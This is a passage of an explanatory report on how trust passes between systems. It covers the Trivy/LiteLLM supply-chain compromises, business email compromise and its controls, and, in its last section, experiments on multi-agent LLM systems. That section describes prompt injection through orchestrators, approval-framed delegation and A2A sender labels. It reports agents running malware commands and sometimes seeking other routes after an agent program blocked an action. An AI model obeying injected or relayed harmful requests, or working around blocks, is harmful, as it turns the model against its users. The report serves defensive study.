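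Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at once. The replacement took several days, according to GitHub's security advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). During that time, an attacker with one working token could have used it to copy the new credentials as they arrived. For example, if a company replaces ten credentials at a rate of one a day, and the attacker's copy of the tenth can read where the company stores the other nine, the attacker can copy those nine replacements. The advisory describes such copying as possible but not proven. Aqua does confirm that some valid credentials survived and that the attackers kept their access.

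On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and altered two companion tools that run it on GitHub. In one, they redirected 76 of the 77 version labels to their own code. A project that had safely used one of those versions for years would now run the attackers' code under the same label. That code copied any secrets it could find and then ran the normal scan, so users got the results they expected.

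According to Aqua's timeline, the attack was contained in about three hours, though the advisory shows that one of the altered tools remained available for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing ready-to-run software. These stayed up for about ten hours. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It builds them on separate systems and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

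LiteLLM's build system had run the compromised scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons why this exposed its publishing credentials. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. The publishing credentials were permanent. LiteLLM had also not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so a new release could enter the build without anyone at the company choosing it.

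On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, five days after the March attack on Trivy, a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install packages. A second version followed 13 minutes later and ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never called LiteLLM. The attackers apparently bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded both versions directly, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

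The poisoned versions also reached people who had never chosen LiteLLM, because several frameworks for building AI agents install it automatically. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* recounts that one of these people, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, exposed the attack while testing an MCP plugin for the coding tool Cursor that installed LiteLLM. A bug in the malicious code started so many processes that machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro estimates that the theft could have continued unnoticed for days or weeks without that bug.

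### How long the poisoned releases were up, and whom they reached

Dholakia and Jaff say the poisoned LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported a problem. The longer period is more plausible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its download figures fit that period better. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the poisoned versions, or about 780 a minute over two and a half hours. Over 40 minutes, the rate would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the usual 1,700 for all LiteLLM versions together. LiteLLM advises users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

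Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, since one company's build system can download a package hundreds of times a day. Two security companies obtained better evidence in August 2026: about 434,000 files that the attackers had collected. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 captures from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, and CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 companies.

Most of these organisations were probably exposed through Trivy rather than LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 records, one per organisation, and found that 2,085 (95%) showed stolen data from before 24 March, before the poisoned LiteLLM existed. The earliest record dates from 19 March at 18:05 UTC, 22 minutes after the attack on Trivy's tools began. GitGuardian (2026) attributes all the stolen data to the poisoned LiteLLM's 40 minutes on PyPI. If the timestamps are right, that can't be correct, and an organisation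 that checked only for LiteLLM may have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

None of these totals is a count of confirmed victims. CloudSEK warned, in a statement reproduced by CPO Magazine, that its figures don't prove that every listed organisation was compromised. The figures could also be too low, because many of the files contain working passwords but no name or address identifying the owner. The evidence is stronger in at least one case. According to SOCRadar, the European Union's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

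### A second LiteLLM compromise, through an agent platform

LiteLLM suffered another attack in October 2026, which no source has linked to the first. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

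On 10 October, after the key had been exposed, possibly publicly, for 136 days, an attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform's agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. The token they had inherited belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation, and nobody had restricted its permissions. The attacker took it, gained control of every repository and used that control to steal two engineers' tokens.

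LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it. That week it had relaxed the rule so that any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The two approvals were not independent, because the attacker had obtained both tokens through the same platform. Wang points out that the owner's token could remove the stricter rule, so that rule might not have stopped the attack either.

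PyPI froze the release after about 1 hour and 45 minutes. By then users had downloaded it some 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, cited in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could be used to run. As of 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

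### What the cases have in common

Five features recur in the four main cases: valid credentials, official or signed channels, access broader than the task required, slow revocation, and stolen secrets that give access to the next system.

| Case | What the next link trusted | Access that went too far | How long the way in stayed open | What stolen secrets opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | A genuine signature on an update | Orion's broad access to customers' networks | Almost nine months after the first poisoned update | Email and cloud accounts |
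| 3CX | Signed software from two suppliers, and an employee's login | A work login on a personal computer | At least three months inside 3CX | 3CX's network and build systems |
| Salesloft Drift | OAuth tokens that customers had approved | One store with the tokens of every customer | At least 12 days of access to customers' data | Possibly cloud accounts; no further use seen by late August 2025 |
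| Trivy and LiteLLM | Official downloads and a valid publishing token | A scanner able to read publishing credentials | 18 days from disclosure to the March attack | One software project after another |

The attackers mostly did not have to break a security check at the point where trust passed from one organisation to the next. Salesforce received a valid token, and the software SolarWinds' customers installed carried a valid signature. The attacks also did not require anyone to believe a false message, unlike payment fraud through a trusted mailbox. The same official channels now deliver agent frameworks and skills, and attackers have already poisoned releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework and published malicious skills.

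Attenuation would have helped most in the LiteLLM case. A scanner doesn't need a publishing token, so LiteLLM could easily have withheld it and broken the chain there. Drift needed access to its customers' Salesforce records, and the greater danger was that one intruder could collect every customer's token from Drift. Orion's access would have been even harder to limit, because a program that monitors a network needs access to most of it. A customer could still have restricted which outside addresses Orion could contact.

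Stolen credentials keep working until they are revoked, so the speed of revocation mattered. Revoking Drift's tokens ended the thefts one day after Salesloft's first public alert. Aqua had known about the February theft for 18 days when the attackers struck again, and LiteLLM knew about its exposed key for more than four months. Replacing credentials is slow and disruptive because anything that still depends on an old one stops working, which is presumably why some companies postponed or staggered it.

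PyPI recommends short-lived publishing tokens for this reason, and LiteLLM adopted them after March. Such tokens are less useful to a thief who wants to save them for later. They did not prevent the October attack, because the intruder took control of the release system and had it publish the malicious version in the normal way.

PyPI also recommends waiting a few days, for example three, before installing any new release. This would have kept out all the poisoned LiteLLM versions, which PyPI removed or froze within hours. It would not have stopped the Orion update, which went undetected for months, or the altered Trivy tool, which appeared under old version numbers. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to make exceptions for those.

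Stolen secrets can turn one compromise into a series. Datadog's *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) follows the 2026 campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript code, then to a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, to LiteLLM and, on 27 March, to a package from the communications company Telnyx. On npm, a self-spreading program used stolen publishing tokens to infect 28 packages in under a minute, according to Trend Micro. The February token therefore gave the attackers much wider reach than its written permissions, which applied only to Aqua's own projects.

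### What case reports leave out

These reports cover only successful attacks that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a given supplier is to suffer such an attack next year. The SolarWinds figures show only how selective the attackers were once they could reach about 18,000 customers.

Luck also affected which cases were discovered. FireEye's investigation began with an unfamiliar phone on one employee's account, and the March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because the malicious code had a bug. More careful attackers may still be inside other suppliers. The accounts come partly from companies with reputations and contracts to protect, and investigators revised several of them within days after finding, for example, that the Drift breach extended beyond Salesforce.

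The features shared by the four victims also need caution, because overly broad tokens and slow revocation may be just as common at companies that have never had a breach. If so, we can learn little from four famous cases about how much these features raise the risk. Measuring that would require comparing the victims with similar suppliers that were not breached. Individual steps in an attack provide better evidence when the missing safeguard is plain. In October, for instance, the attacker entered LiteLLM's agent platform with a key that staff had marked for revocation in May.

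## Business email compromise: requests believed because of who sent them

An employee who pays a criminal because of business email compromise is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. To divert payment of a supplier's invoice, the criminal first needs to know who owes money to whom, when it is due and how the two sides usually write to each other. A criminal who has hijacked a mailbox can learn this from years of correspondence, while an imitator has to find it out some other way. The criminal then waits for a real debt and announces a change of bank details, often by replying in an existing conversation. Everything in the message except the account number may be true: the supplier did deliver the parts, the amount is right and the customer was about to pay.

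According to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, the FBI counts at least six types of fraud as BEC. In one, a fraudster posing as the chief executive tells the finance chief to wire money. In another, a fraudster posing as an executive asks for copies of employees' tax information. The definition in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also covers fraud through compromised phone numbers and virtual meetings.

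### An imitated supplier: the Rimasauskas case

Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from two American internet companies by impersonating Quanta, which built servers and other components for both. *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2019) describes the scheme without naming the victims. CyberScoop identified them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million.

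Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the supplier and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Between about 2013 and 2015, employees of the two companies received emails that appeared to come from the supplier's staff, with instructions to pay what the companies owed for real goods and services into the new accounts. Both companies regularly did business worth millions of dollars with the supplier, so large payments to a company of that name were normal.

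To satisfy the banks that handled the money, Rimasauskas also arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters, with signatures and corporate stamps that appeared to come from the victims. The banks therefore saw documents in which the victims, who believed they were dealing with their supplier, seemed to confirm the payments. He quickly moved the money to accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong.

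Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017. A New York judge later sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. Google and Facebook said they had recovered most of their money, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*. Recovering that much is unusual after a fraud that ran for about two years, and smaller companies are unlikely to get as much help.

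### When the mailbox is real

Mail systems commonly run two checks on a sender. SPF compares the sending server with a public list of servers allowed to send mail for the domain, which is the part of the address after the @ sign. DKIM checks a digital signature made on the domain's behalf. Both can expose an email that forges a supplier's exact address, but they don't stop a criminal who registers a similar domain with one letter changed, because the criminal can set up SPF and DKIM for that domain too.

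A careful clerk might still notice the changed letter in the address. But if the criminal has hijacked the supplier's mailbox, the address is correct, and the email passes both checks because it comes from the supplier's account. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) used a pass on either check as evidence that a phishing email came from a hijacked account and not from an outsider.

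A criminal hijacked the mailbox of a supplier that Baltimore's city government paid monthly, according to the inspector general's findings in CBS News' *OIG Report* (2022). The criminal used the mailbox to ask city staff to change the supplier's bank details, and they did so on 21 December 2020. The city sent a payment to the new account the next day, but the receiving bank flagged it as fraudulent and returned the money.

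Two weeks later the criminal asked the city to send the payments to a third bank. This time the request came with a letter and a voided cheque in the supplier's name, and someone claiming to be the supplier's chief financial officer phoned the finance department. The city paid $376,213 two days after the request. When the bank froze the account, $38,730 was left.

The returned payment should have made staff suspicious of any further change. But they had no list of who was authorised to sign for each supplier and relied on the heads of other departments to know. They also accepted the phone call without verifying the change themselves. The letter, the cheque and the call probably all came from the same criminal, though they looked like separate pieces of evidence.

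### From one mailbox to the next

An attacker can also use a hijacked mailbox to hijack others. In June 2023 Microsoft described a campaign against banks and other financial firms that began with emails from a supplier they trusted. A few of the targets let trusted suppliers' emails through automatically, which helped the attacker avoid detection.

The emails led to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. When an employee entered a password and login code, the attacker used them on the real service and received a session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in. Like the tokens stolen from Drift, the cookie worked for anyone who had it. The attacker could read the employee's email and documents, and set up a rule that hid incoming messages.

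The attacker sent more than 16,000 emails from that mailbox to the employee's contacts, inside and outside the company, choosing the recipients from recent conversations. Some recipients wrote back to ask whether the email was genuine, but their replies went to the same mailbox. The attacker answered them, possibly to assure them that it was, and then deleted the exchange.

Colleagues who clicked the link became targets of the same login theft. The attacker started another round of emails from one of their mailboxes, and Microsoft interrupted it by cancelling that user's session. Changing passwords alone would not have ended the attack, because a stolen session can stay active after a password change and the attacker had added a phone number to receive the first employee's login codes. Microsoft sells the products that detected the campaign and gave no figure for money lost, so its account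 is better evidence of how the attack spread than of how much harm it did.

Ho and colleagues estimated how often one hijacked account leads to another, using 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All 92 were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company that employed several of the researchers. The team found 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations. These accounts had sent 1,902 phishing emails to about 101,000 people. The sample purposely included 23 organisations with reported attacks, so 33 out of 92 isn't a reliable estimate of how common attacks are. Among the 69 chosen at random, 10 (14%) had at least one attack in the seven months.

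The researchers couldn't see directly which attacks had succeeded. They counted an attack as successful if a recipient later sent phishing emails too, and if the two attacks were linked by similar content or by a reply suggesting that the recipient had been fooled. The second attack also had to follow within two days unless the messages or links were nearly identical. By this test, 17 of the 154 accounts (11%) led to at least one more compromised account, 23 in total.

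That is about 0.15 new accounts for each hijacked one. If the count were complete, most chains of hijacked accounts would soon die out, because a chain keeps growing only if each account leads to more than one other on average. But the method misses accounts in other organisations and accounts that an attacker used only to read mail. It could also overcount by linking two accounts that the attacker hijacked separately.

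Most of these attackers relied on volume. The median successful attacker gained one account for every 542 colleagues contacted. Only 7% of the incidents used content specific to the organisation or the recipient, even though the attackers could draw on the account owner's correspondence. As in Microsoft's case, attackers sometimes answered doubts. People replied to 107 of the hijacked accounts, and in 27 of those the attacker wrote back with reassurance.

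The study is therefore better evidence about mass password theft than about invoice fraud. In the attacks users reported, only 12 hijacked accounts sent a fake wire transfer request or a malicious attachment. The study's own detector looked for links and for emails with many recipients, so it would probably miss a criminal who sends a single well-timed email about an invoice.

### Reported losses

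The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, received 24,768 complaints of BEC in 2025, up from 21,442 in 2024. Reported losses in 2025 were about $3.05 billion, an average of about $123,000 per complaint, which is six times the average for all crimes reported to IC3. BEC made up 2.5% of complaints and 15% of losses.

This total includes fraud against companies' supplier payments, but also other cases, such as house buyers who received false payment instructions in the name of a title company. The total doesn't separate hijacked mailboxes from imitated ones. A January 2026 survey of 465 corporate staff by the Association for Financial Professionals gives a partial guide (AFP, 2026). BEC had affected 74% of organisations in 2025, and 39% had received genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. Hijacking a mailbox is one way to intercept emails,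 so hijacking is probably common, although the survey can't show how much of the money was lost that way.

True losses are probably higher than reported ones. The annual figures depend on complaints, which an unknown number of victims never submit, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) points out. An earlier FBI notice, *Business Email Compromise* (2024), suggests that a count based on complaints alone misses a great deal. Using complaints, law enforcement reports and filings from financial institutions, it counted $55.5 billion in "exposed" losses worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023. Victims' complaints accounted for only $21.7 billion of that, or 39%. Exposed losses include attempted thefts, so criminals did not keep all of this money.

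Reported losses can also be too high, because victims can file more than one complaint about the same fraud and the FBI removes duplicate losses only as far as it can.

### Checking the account, not the sender

Software can catch some of these emails. Ho and colleagues' detector found 87% of the attacks in their data, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. But it may miss a polite message about a new bank account that contains no link and goes to one person. The customer can't secure the supplier's mailbox, but it can confirm the new account number in a way that doesn't depend on that mailbox. This is why the controls that work best are mostly office procedures.

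A company can guard against fraudulent requests to change a supplier's bank details by phoning the supplier on a number it had on file before the request arrived. A criminal who controls only the supplier's mailbox can't answer that call. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* page recommends confirming any change of account with the person who requested it, face to face or by phone.

The company has to keep a reliable list of contacts, and payments may wait until somebody answers. Still, the calls are cheap. If each one takes half an hour of a clerk's time at $60 an hour, it costs $30. The average reported loss is $123,000, so calling is worthwhile if it prevents one such loss in about every 4,100 changes.

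Calling to confirm a request doesn't verify it if the criminal supplied the phone number. One company in the AFP survey received an email with new bank details from someone posing as a client, and confirmed them by calling the number in that email. It avoided a loss only by luck. A system error sent the first payment to the correct account, and when the fraudster demanded payment again, the second transfer bounced because the fraudulent account couldn't receive wires.

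An incoming call is no substitute for calling a known number, as Baltimore found, because the caller may be the criminal. Voice imitation makes such calls more convincing. Among organisations that experienced payment fraud in 2025, 7% told AFP of a deepfake attempt (faked audio or video). Calling a known number avoids most of this risk, but not if the criminal has also taken over the supplier's phone line or has an accomplice at the supplier.

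A two-approver rule prevents any employee from sending a payment alone. It protects against one careless or dishonest employee, and it takes a second person's time on every payment, or on every payment above a set amount.

A second approval helps much less if both approvers rely on the same false information. At another company in the AFP survey, a criminal took over an important supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices, which passed every usual approval step. The second approver would have helped more by checking something the first had not, such as whether the bank account matched the one in the supplier's original contract.

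Approvers can also assume that a colleague has already verified the account. A rule that names the person responsible for this check avoids that assumption, although a busy approver may still sign without looking.

**Delaying payment.** A company can hold the first payment to a new account for a day or two. This gives staff time to check the request by phone and makes it harder for a criminal to rush them into paying. However, honest suppliers who have changed banks must also wait for their money. Some urgent payments will need exceptions, which a criminal can try to exploit.

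A delay is useful only if somebody uses it to check the request. At the company that approved the fake invoices, staff also entered the criminal's new bank details into the system before the treasury department could confirm them. Emailing the supplier about the change may not help if its mailbox has been hijacked, because the criminal can hide the warning, as the attacker hid incoming mail in Microsoft's case. A phone call or a letter to an established address would be safer.

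Procedures also have to be maintained after the incident that prompted them. After the 2021 payment, Baltimore's finance director said the department had strengthened its protocols. In early 2025 the city lost more than $1.5 million in another supplier fraud, according to Security Boulevard's *Scammer Spoofs a City Supplier, Steals $1.5 Million From Baltimore* (2025). Someone had gained access to a supplier's account in the business software Workday and persuaded city staff to change the supplier's bank details. The inspector general found that the accounts payable department lacked policies and procedures for verifying suppliers.

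Banks can also compare the intended recipient's name with the name on the account. The Baltimore Banner reported that a receiving bank caught a city payment to a fake vendor this way. Officials said city employees had broken no policies, because the person requesting the change had submitted all the required documents. The check would have been less useful against Rimasauskas, whose Latvian company had the same name as the supplier.

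If a payment has gone out, the payer can ask its bank to recall it. The FBI advises doing this immediately and filing a complaint whatever the amount. Asking costs little, although the bank may require the customer to promise to cover any losses the recall causes. Banks' policies differ, and a recall is likely to fail once the criminal has withdrawn the money or moved it through several accounts.

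An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving attempted thefts of $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The 58% is the best available figure for frauds reported quickly enough to act on, but it isn't a recovery rate for BEC, because the incidents included other frauds and victims don't necessarily get frozen money back. Even if all the frozen money had come from BEC, it would equal only 22% of that year's reported BEC losses.

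Of the organisations in the AFP survey that experienced any kind of payment fraud in 2025, 30% said they recovered more than three-quarters of the money they lost and 20% said they recovered none. Organisations with annual revenue below $1 billion did worse, with 24% recovering nothing and another 24% recovering less than a tenth.

The outcome can depend on what other victims have reported. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri lost more than $1.3 million to a false message from a title company, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. The next month a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank whether the payment instructions were valid. They were fraudulent, and the sending bank issued a recall for the payment.

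## Experiments on requests passed between agents

Developers train language models to refuse many harmful requests from users. An agent may respond differently when the same request comes from another agent, because the request can look like part of a job that somebody has already authorised. To test this, researchers have to change only the sender and keep the model, tools and wording the same. Two widely cited studies from 2025 also changed other things, and later experiments suggest that those changes matter a great deal.

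### Running code through an orchestrator

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, planted hostile text in material such as web pages and files, then gave multi-agent systems ordinary tasks that involved reading it. The agent that reads a web page often can't run programs, but it reports what it read to the orchestrator, which can give work to another agent that can run them. If the orchestrator mistakes the hostile text for part of the task, it becomes a confused deputy and uses the second agent on the attacker's behalf.

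With agents running on GPT-4o, the web attack made the system run the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Averaged over all the models tested, the rates ranged from 45% to 64%. Each variant had only ten trials, so its individual rate is rough.

The experiments also included direct requests and ordinary prompt injections for comparison. The attack through the orchestrator could succeed even when the individual agents refused harmful requests and resisted injections, so testing each agent alone would have missed the problem. In July 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits released its own demonstrations of the same kind of attack in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*.

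Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated groups of agents working towards a shared goal, with an attacker controlling one of them. Malicious instructions spread over several handovers, as each agent that accepted them passed them to others.

These experiments show that a request can gain authority as it moves through a system. The request also changes form on the way, so the results don't establish that agents trust other agents more than they trust people.

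### The same command from a user, a document and an agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would run a command that installed malware on a test machine. In the first set-up, a user sent the command to an agent. In the second, the agent came across the command in hidden text while looking something up in a document for an innocent user. In the third, one agent found the hidden text and passed the command to a second agent, which had access to the machine's command line.

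Every model ran the command at least once when another agent sent it. It was easy for a model to count as vulnerable, since each faced six versions of the attack, with up to three runs of each, and a single success was enough. The differences between users and agents are smaller when measured by how many of the 108 combinations of model and version succeeded.

| Where the command came from | Models that ran it at least once | Combinations of model and version that succeeded |
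|---|---|---|
| A user | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| A document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

Some models responded very differently depending on where the request came from. Llama 4 refused all six versions when they came from a user or a document, but ran four when they came from another agent. Claude Opus 4 ran two from a user, one from a document and five from another agent. Lupinacci and colleagues concluded that models apply weaker safety rules to other AI systems than to people.

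However, the second agent received a different message. The user's message and the hidden text surrounded the command with heavy-handed pressure, such as orders to act at once without asking for confirmation. The first agent dropped this and passed on only the command. A model may well be less likely to refuse a bare command than one surrounded by threats and odd spelling. The second agent's standing instructions also differed: they told it that other agents would call on it for specific operations. Llama 4 may have been responding to the sender, the missing pressure or these instructions. Sending the bare command from a user would have helped to separate these explanations.

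An additional test shows that requests from agents aren't always more dangerous than those from users or documents. The researchers gave three of the models only a tool for checking network connections. The attack still worked when it came from a user or a document, but failed when it came through another agent, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the attack through another agent succeeded again on all three models.

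### Separating the wording from the sender

In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate several of these influences. They used a planner, which turns a task into steps, and an executor, which carries out the steps. They wrote 30 harmful scenarios, including data theft, financial fraud and sabotage, each with a plain version and a version reworded as routine work. For example, a request to transfer $5,000 to an attacker became a request to pay a vendor's invoice.

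Four small models served as executors: GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. Claude Haiku was the planner for the other three, and GPT-4o-mini was the planner for Claude Haiku. Each scenario ran three times in each of five conditions, giving 90 results for every cell below. The figures are the percentages of responses that another model, acting as judge, counted as complying.

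| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, from a user | 43.3 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 35.6 |
| Reworded request, from a user | 64.4 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| Planner's answer to the reworded request, sent as a user's message | 41.1 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 41.1 |
| Planner's answer to the plain request, described as approved | 31.1 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
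| Planner's answer to the reworded request, described as approved | 43.3 | 8.9 | 38.9 | 56.7 |

The study makes three comparisons between these conditions. Subtracting the first row from the second gives the effect of rewording, with no other agent involved. Subtracting the second from the third gives the effect of adding the planner, which might refuse, add a warning or write out useful steps. Subtracting the third from the last gives the effect of telling the executor that the planner "has validated and approved" the task.

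Gemini complied with 8 of 90 plain requests (8.9%). Rewording the requests raised that to 21, passing the reworded requests through the planner raised it to 25, and adding the statement of approval raised it to 35 (38.9%). Rewording therefore accounted for 13 of the 27 additional cases without any other agent being involved, and comparing only the first and last conditions would have wrongly counted those 13 as effects of delegation.

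Still, that breakdown depends on the order of the changes. When the planner received Gemini's plain requests and the planner's answers reached Gemini as approved tasks, Gemini complied 34 times out of 90, almost as many as with the attacker's rewording. The planner may do some of the rewording itself when it turns a request into steps, which would explain why the attacker's version added little.

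For GPT-4o-mini, the total effect was zero because two large effects cancelled out. Rewording raised compliance by 21 percentage points, and the planner then lowered it by 23. Telling Claude Haiku that a task had approval lowered its compliance by 17 points, whereas the same information raised Gemini's.

Rewording had the most consistent effect in the study, but 30 scenarios were too few to establish it. None of the twelve comparisons (three for each of four models) remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers then added 84 scenarios adapted from four existing tests of agent safety. Across all 114 scenarios, rewording raised compliance by 16 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and by 24 for DeepSeek, and these increases remained significant after the correction. Rewording had almost no effect on Claude Haiku.

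GPT-4o was no less sensitive to rewording than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It complied with fewer plain requests (33% against 43%), but rewording them raised its compliance rate to 61%.

### What the planner and the approval contribute

A planner protected the executor mainly by refusing. As planner, Claude Haiku refused 47% of the plain harmful requests but only 9% of the reworded ones. With GPT-4o-mini as executor and plain requests, compliance was 6.3% when the planner refused and 78.6% when it produced steps.

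That second figure is higher than the 64.4% for reworded requests sent straight to the same executor, and the researchers suggest that a planner's steps can make a request more dangerous. But the two groups aren't quite comparable, because the planner probably refused the most obviously harmful scenarios, and the executor might have accepted the rest even without the planner's steps.

The choice of planner also affected compliance. When Gemini was both planner and executor, it complied with 75.6% of reworded, approved requests, about twice the rate with Claude as planner. A company that tested only its executor would have missed this difference. It would also have ranked the four models misleadingly, because Gemini complied least often with plain requests from a user.

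The effect of approval depended on one sentence in the executor's instructions. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek each complied with 60% of harmful tasks when the instructions described the planner's work as validated. When the instructions told them to evaluate the task independently, the rates fell to 13% and 23%. The wording is easy to change, but the published comparison covers only harmful tasks, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work a more sceptical agent would refuse.

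In the invoice example, this is the difference between telling the payment agent that the orchestrator has approved a payment and asking it to judge the payment for itself. Asking it to judge helps only if it has information to judge by, and the payment agent has no record of where the account number came from.

The study's measure of rewording has the same problem. Paying a vendor's invoice is harmless if the invoice is real, and the executor often had no way to know whether it was. Liu and colleagues did not have people check that each reworded request still called for the same harmful result. Models may therefore have complied more often partly because the reworded requests looked like ordinary work.

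The choice of judge changed the results considerably. GPT-4o-mini was the main judge, and Claude Haiku and Gemini scored 898 of the same outputs. Pairs of judges agreed only moderately, and GPT-4o-mini found the most compliance. It rated the GPT executor as complying in 48% of cases, while Claude Haiku put the figure at 20% and Gemini at 26%.

The judges also disagreed about what caused Gemini's rise. Claude Haiku's scores, from a smaller sample with one run per scenario, showed an effect of only 3 points for rewording and 20 for approval. But all three judges found that approval raised Gemini's compliance and lowered Claude's. The direction of those two effects is therefore more reliable than the claim that rewording matters more than approval.

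The executors had no real tools and only wrote text. The judge counted detailed instructions for a harmful act as compliance. The study therefore measures how willing a model is to go along with a request, not whether the system around it would let the request succeed.

These results make the 2025 finding hard to accept as it stands, because Lupinacci and colleagues changed the wording, the sender and the agent's instructions together, and Liu and colleagues found that wording and instructions can each change compliance by tens of points. Another agent's approval does seem to make some models more likely to comply, but it made Claude Haiku more cautious. Even the effect on Gemini isn't evidence that it trusts AI systems more than people, because a person who claimed that a manager had approved the task might have had the same effect.

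### Requests from a stranger's agent

In those experiments, the agents that exchanged requests belonged to one system. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) tested requests from an outside agent that connected properly through A2A, as the supplier's agent does in the invoice example. The attacking agent had a valid login to send tasks, but no direct access to the target's files or tools. It tried to persuade the target to install a program that, once running, would let the attacker take decoy files without the target's further help.

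Han combined three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. Han ran three forms of the attack 20 times each on each of the 15 combinations, for 900 runs in all. By recording the traffic between each agent program and its model, Han could see what had stopped an attack.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
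| The model began the harmful task and then stopped | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model went ahead, but the agent program blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker obtained the files | 243 | 27.0% |

The attack succeeded in 12% of runs against Hermes, 24% against OpenClaw and 45% against Claude Code. All three used the same five models, so the programs around the models made a large difference. Han traced part of this difference to how each program introduced the message. Hermes labeled the message as untrusted and from a remote agent. Claude Code does not support A2A itself, so it added no such label. OpenClaw's label recorded that the message had arrived over A2A, but it also named the sender as "user" and classed the message as a user's request, so a message from a stranger's agent appeared to come from the model's own user.

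Han tested the label's effect on Hermes with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a combination that had refused one form of the attack in all 20 runs. After Han replaced the warning with a more neutral label, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 runs (60%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the change from zero.

However, the new label called the message "a routine peer message", so the change added some reassurance as well as removing a warning. Han also picked this combination because Hermes had done much better on it than the other programs had, so the label probably makes less difference elsewhere.

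The agent program sometimes blocked actions that the model would have allowed. In one form of the attack, Kimi complied in every run under OpenClaw, but OpenClaw blocked the action every time. The same attack on Kimi succeeded every time under Claude Code. Blocking one action was often not enough, because blocked models frequently looked for another way to achieve the same result. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and agent program, GLM-5.3 with OpenClaw, fully resisted all three forms of the attack.

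The tests show that the same model may accept or refuse a request depending on how the software describes the sender. Han did not compare the agents' requests with identical ones from a human user, so the tests can't show whether the models deferred to agents because they were agents.

### Newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 studies and in Liu and colleagues' experiment are well behind the best available in December 2026. Tests of newer models for related weaknesses suggest that openly harmful requests are now the easier ones for models to refuse.

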